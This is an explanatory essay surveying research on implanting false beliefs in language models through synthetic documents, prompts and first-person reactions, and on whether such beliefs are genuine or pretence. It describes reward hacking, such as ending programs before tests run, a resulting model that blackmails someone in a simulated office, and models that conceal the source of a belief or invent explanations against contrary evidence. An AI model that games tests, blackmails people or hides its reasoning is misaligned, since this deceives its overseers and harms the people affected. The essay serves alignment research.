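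Changes to training can reduce the problem. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success rate on reversed questions from almost zero to 50% by changing the training data. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) suggests that such remedies can leave a model with a separate entry for each direction. If so, the model would answer both questions without storing a single fact that supports both answers.

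### Forty thousand documents about cake

A single sentence may be too little to create a belief. People usually learn a fact along with reasons for it and examples of how it matters. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic document finetuning, a method that imitates this, in *Believe It or Not*. One of their false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

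The researchers begin with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. A language model suggests types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each type. It then writes and revises 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. The researchers mix in the same number of ordinary web pages so that the model doesn't bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. They then train the model to predict this text, much as in its original training. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, with one false fact at a time and 24 facts in all.

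They compared this with two other methods. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and they kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they split the description into single-sentence claims and used AlphaEdit. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it was built to change simple links, not whole stories.

Slocum and colleagues measured depth in three ways:

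- **Use.** The model writes code for a smart oven, answers questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests states the baking temperature.
- **Resistance to scrutiny.** The researchers tell the model that it has been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also ask it to find the errors in a text that assumes the false fact, and have another model argue against it for four turns.
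- **Similarity to true facts.** Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classify the implanted fact and the fact it replaced.

Direct editing did badly at nearly everything. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks about as well as models trained on documents, but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the challenger. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one answer, a version of Qwen 3 32B noted that 350°F is common advice but still chose the false figure, 450°F.

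The ordinary probes classified both prompted and trained-in falsehoods as true and the original facts as false. But the prompted models easily dropped the falsehoods when challenged, so such a probe evidently can't distinguish claims a model will keep asserting from claims it will abandon. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes on them to tell true from false, always testing on a fact left out of training. Including implanted true facts kept the probes from simply detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents.

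How well a fact took depended on how plausible it was to begin with:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of document training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Withstood challenge; the stricter probes detected none |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Withstood challenge; the stricter probes missed three of five |
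| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly withstood challenge; the stricter probes detected it |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge; the stricter probes detected it |

The model trained on the gravity documents used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The false law had not replaced the correct one, and the model used one or the other depending on the task.

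The variety of documents also mattered. When the researchers instead used 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the model answered direct questions just as well but used the fact much less in related tasks. Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force the model to connect the fact with the rest of what it has learned. Alternatively, varied documents may state more of the fact's consequences, which would leave the model less to infer. Testing the model on questions whose answers appear in none of the documents would help separate these explanations.

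The models also acquired the false facts differently from the way people usually form beliefs. They learned the claims equally well whether the documents credited them to famous institutions or to invented ones. In another experiment, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notices reduced the effect of the training only for blatantly false claims. The models could recognise the notices when asked about them, but learned from the documents anyway. If belief has to respond to evidence, as Friedman and Duede require, this counts against calling an implanted fact a belief in the full sense, however well the model defends it afterwards.

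### One model for any fact

Document training needs a new run for every fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to produce a single model that would believe any fact supplied in its prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a prompt that stated the document's fact in a labelled slot. They then filled the slot with facts the model had not been trained on and used the model as an ordinary chatbot.

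A response counted as a success only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as the source, even in the written reasoning. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts, then by about ten points for each tenfold increase in facts, reaching 86% at 10,000. Some responses also included made-up explanations for evidence against the facts. When the slot stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, a version of OLMo 2 7B attributed Apple's own account of starting in Cupertino in 1976 to confusion caused by a later rebranding.

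When a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite, the trained model still asserted the false fact after both challenges in only 47% of conversations. The original model did so in 0.6%, while models trained on documents about a single fact did so more often than the trained model. Further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source raised the 47% to 55%. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this reward could also have taught the model to hide where the fact came from.

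One test for hidden doubt was to translate the model's activations into words and count terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These were common when the original model read a false fact in the slot, and almost absent in the trained model. But before the reward training, the count didn't predict which facts the model would abandon when challenged. The training also lowered the count for false statements outside the slot. It may have suppressed this sign of doubt without removing the doubt.

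The method looked less promising in a larger model. Qwen3.6 27B acted on about 90% of the facts, but mostly by explicitly following the prompt. It acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

### Learning incompetence from a late bus

These experiments state the false fact outright. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (October 2026), Wu, Li and colleagues tried to implant a belief without stating it. They started from the theory, used in cognitive behavioural therapy, that a few core beliefs about oneself, such as "I am incapable" or "I am unlovable", shape how a person reacts, copes and explains events.

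Researchers trained ten open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights, on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each version of a model learned reactions written from one of six beliefs: that the speaker was worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. They then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each question, one for each belief. They analysed only the kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how the speaker copes or why something happened. The models chose the reply that matched their training 31 to 41% of the time, up from 16.7%.

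The models' behaviour changed too. Versions trained on reactions that follow from believing oneself incapable said "I don't know" to factual questions 7 to 16 percentage points more often than versions trained on the opposite belief. When the researchers removed that option, both versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. On the questions that both then got right, the "incapable" version had been about three to six times as likely as the other to say it didn't know. The training had evidently left the stored facts much the same but changed the model's readiness to state them. The "worthless" versions were also less likely to express a need of their own.

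This is good evidence that training on a few reactions can change attitudes that a model both states and acts on, but weaker evidence that the model has a belief about *itself*. The models' judgements about other people shifted by similar amounts, even for someone who never appeared in the training. A person who came to feel incapable would not normally conclude that everyone else felt the same way. The model may have learned something closer to a general picture of how people think, which it applies to whichever speaker it is describing. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern of responses, and did not test whether the pattern survives contrary evidence.

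### Depth in more than one direction

Depth is a matter of degree, but the results don't fit on a single scale. A prompted model may apply a false fact widely and then drop it at the first challenge. The model with the altered law of gravity relied on it in calculations but rejected it in criticism. As with the host who served anchovies to a vegetarian, such inconsistency doesn't rule out something like a belief. On Schwitzgebel's account, both models would probably be in-between cases.

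Jose and Stastny found in *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) that an implanted belief can pass tests of whether the model uses it and resists giving it up, and still not affect what the model learns next. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this sometimes behave worse in unrelated ways, such as blackmailing someone in a simulated office. Telling a model during training that the hacking is acceptable can prevent this other bad behavior, presumably because the model then doesn't associate the hacking with wrongdoing.

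Jose and Stastny tried to give Llama 3.3 70B the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea to related tasks and kept to it in debate. But when they then trained it on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Its scores on a combined measure of bad behaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents.

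Documents could steer later learning when they created an association the model didn't already have. Jose and Stastny trained another copy on documents claiming that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, this model judged actions this way more often, while a model that learned to cheat without the documents did not. They infer that documents can add an association more easily than override one the model learned from far more text.

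The experiment used only one model and one set of coding problems, and "reward hacking is acceptable" is partly a value judgement, so the result may not apply to implanted facts such as baking temperatures. It does show that the usual tests of belief depth are incomplete, because they measure only what a model says and does now, and a belief should also affect what its holder concludes from later experience.

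### Could it all be pretence?

A model might pass every test of depth by consistently pretending that the false fact is true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that models readily play roles, and that it is often unclear whether a prompt has changed what a model believes or only what it is acting out. They think training doesn't remove this difficulty, because researchers still have to infer the model's beliefs and motives from its behavior.

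In one test of the objection that such a model is only pretending, Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that the false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but much worse when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. This shows that training on documents produces something that holds up better than pretending on instruction. The trained model could still be pretending more persistently, though, because a model that follows instructions can treat a request to say what it really believes as permission to stop pretending.

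In the other, more informative test, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which an instruction said that the facts were false and that the model must pretend otherwise. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the false facts. After training on ordinary documents, however, the model asserted the false facts without any instruction, even when a notice called the documents false. Learning to pretend therefore has different results from learning from documents, at least in this model.

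If a model were only pretending that cakes bake at 450°F, like the actor who plays a flat-earther, it should still use 350°F in some situations, perhaps in a task where it would lose points for burning a cake. Researchers can look for such situations by changing the task or its context and checking which temperature the model uses. If they never found one, a dispositionalist would have little reason to keep calling the model's behaviour pretence. A representationalist would also want to know whether the model still stored the old fact intact, so that later training might bring it out again, as seems to have happened with the old link between cheating and wrongdoing.
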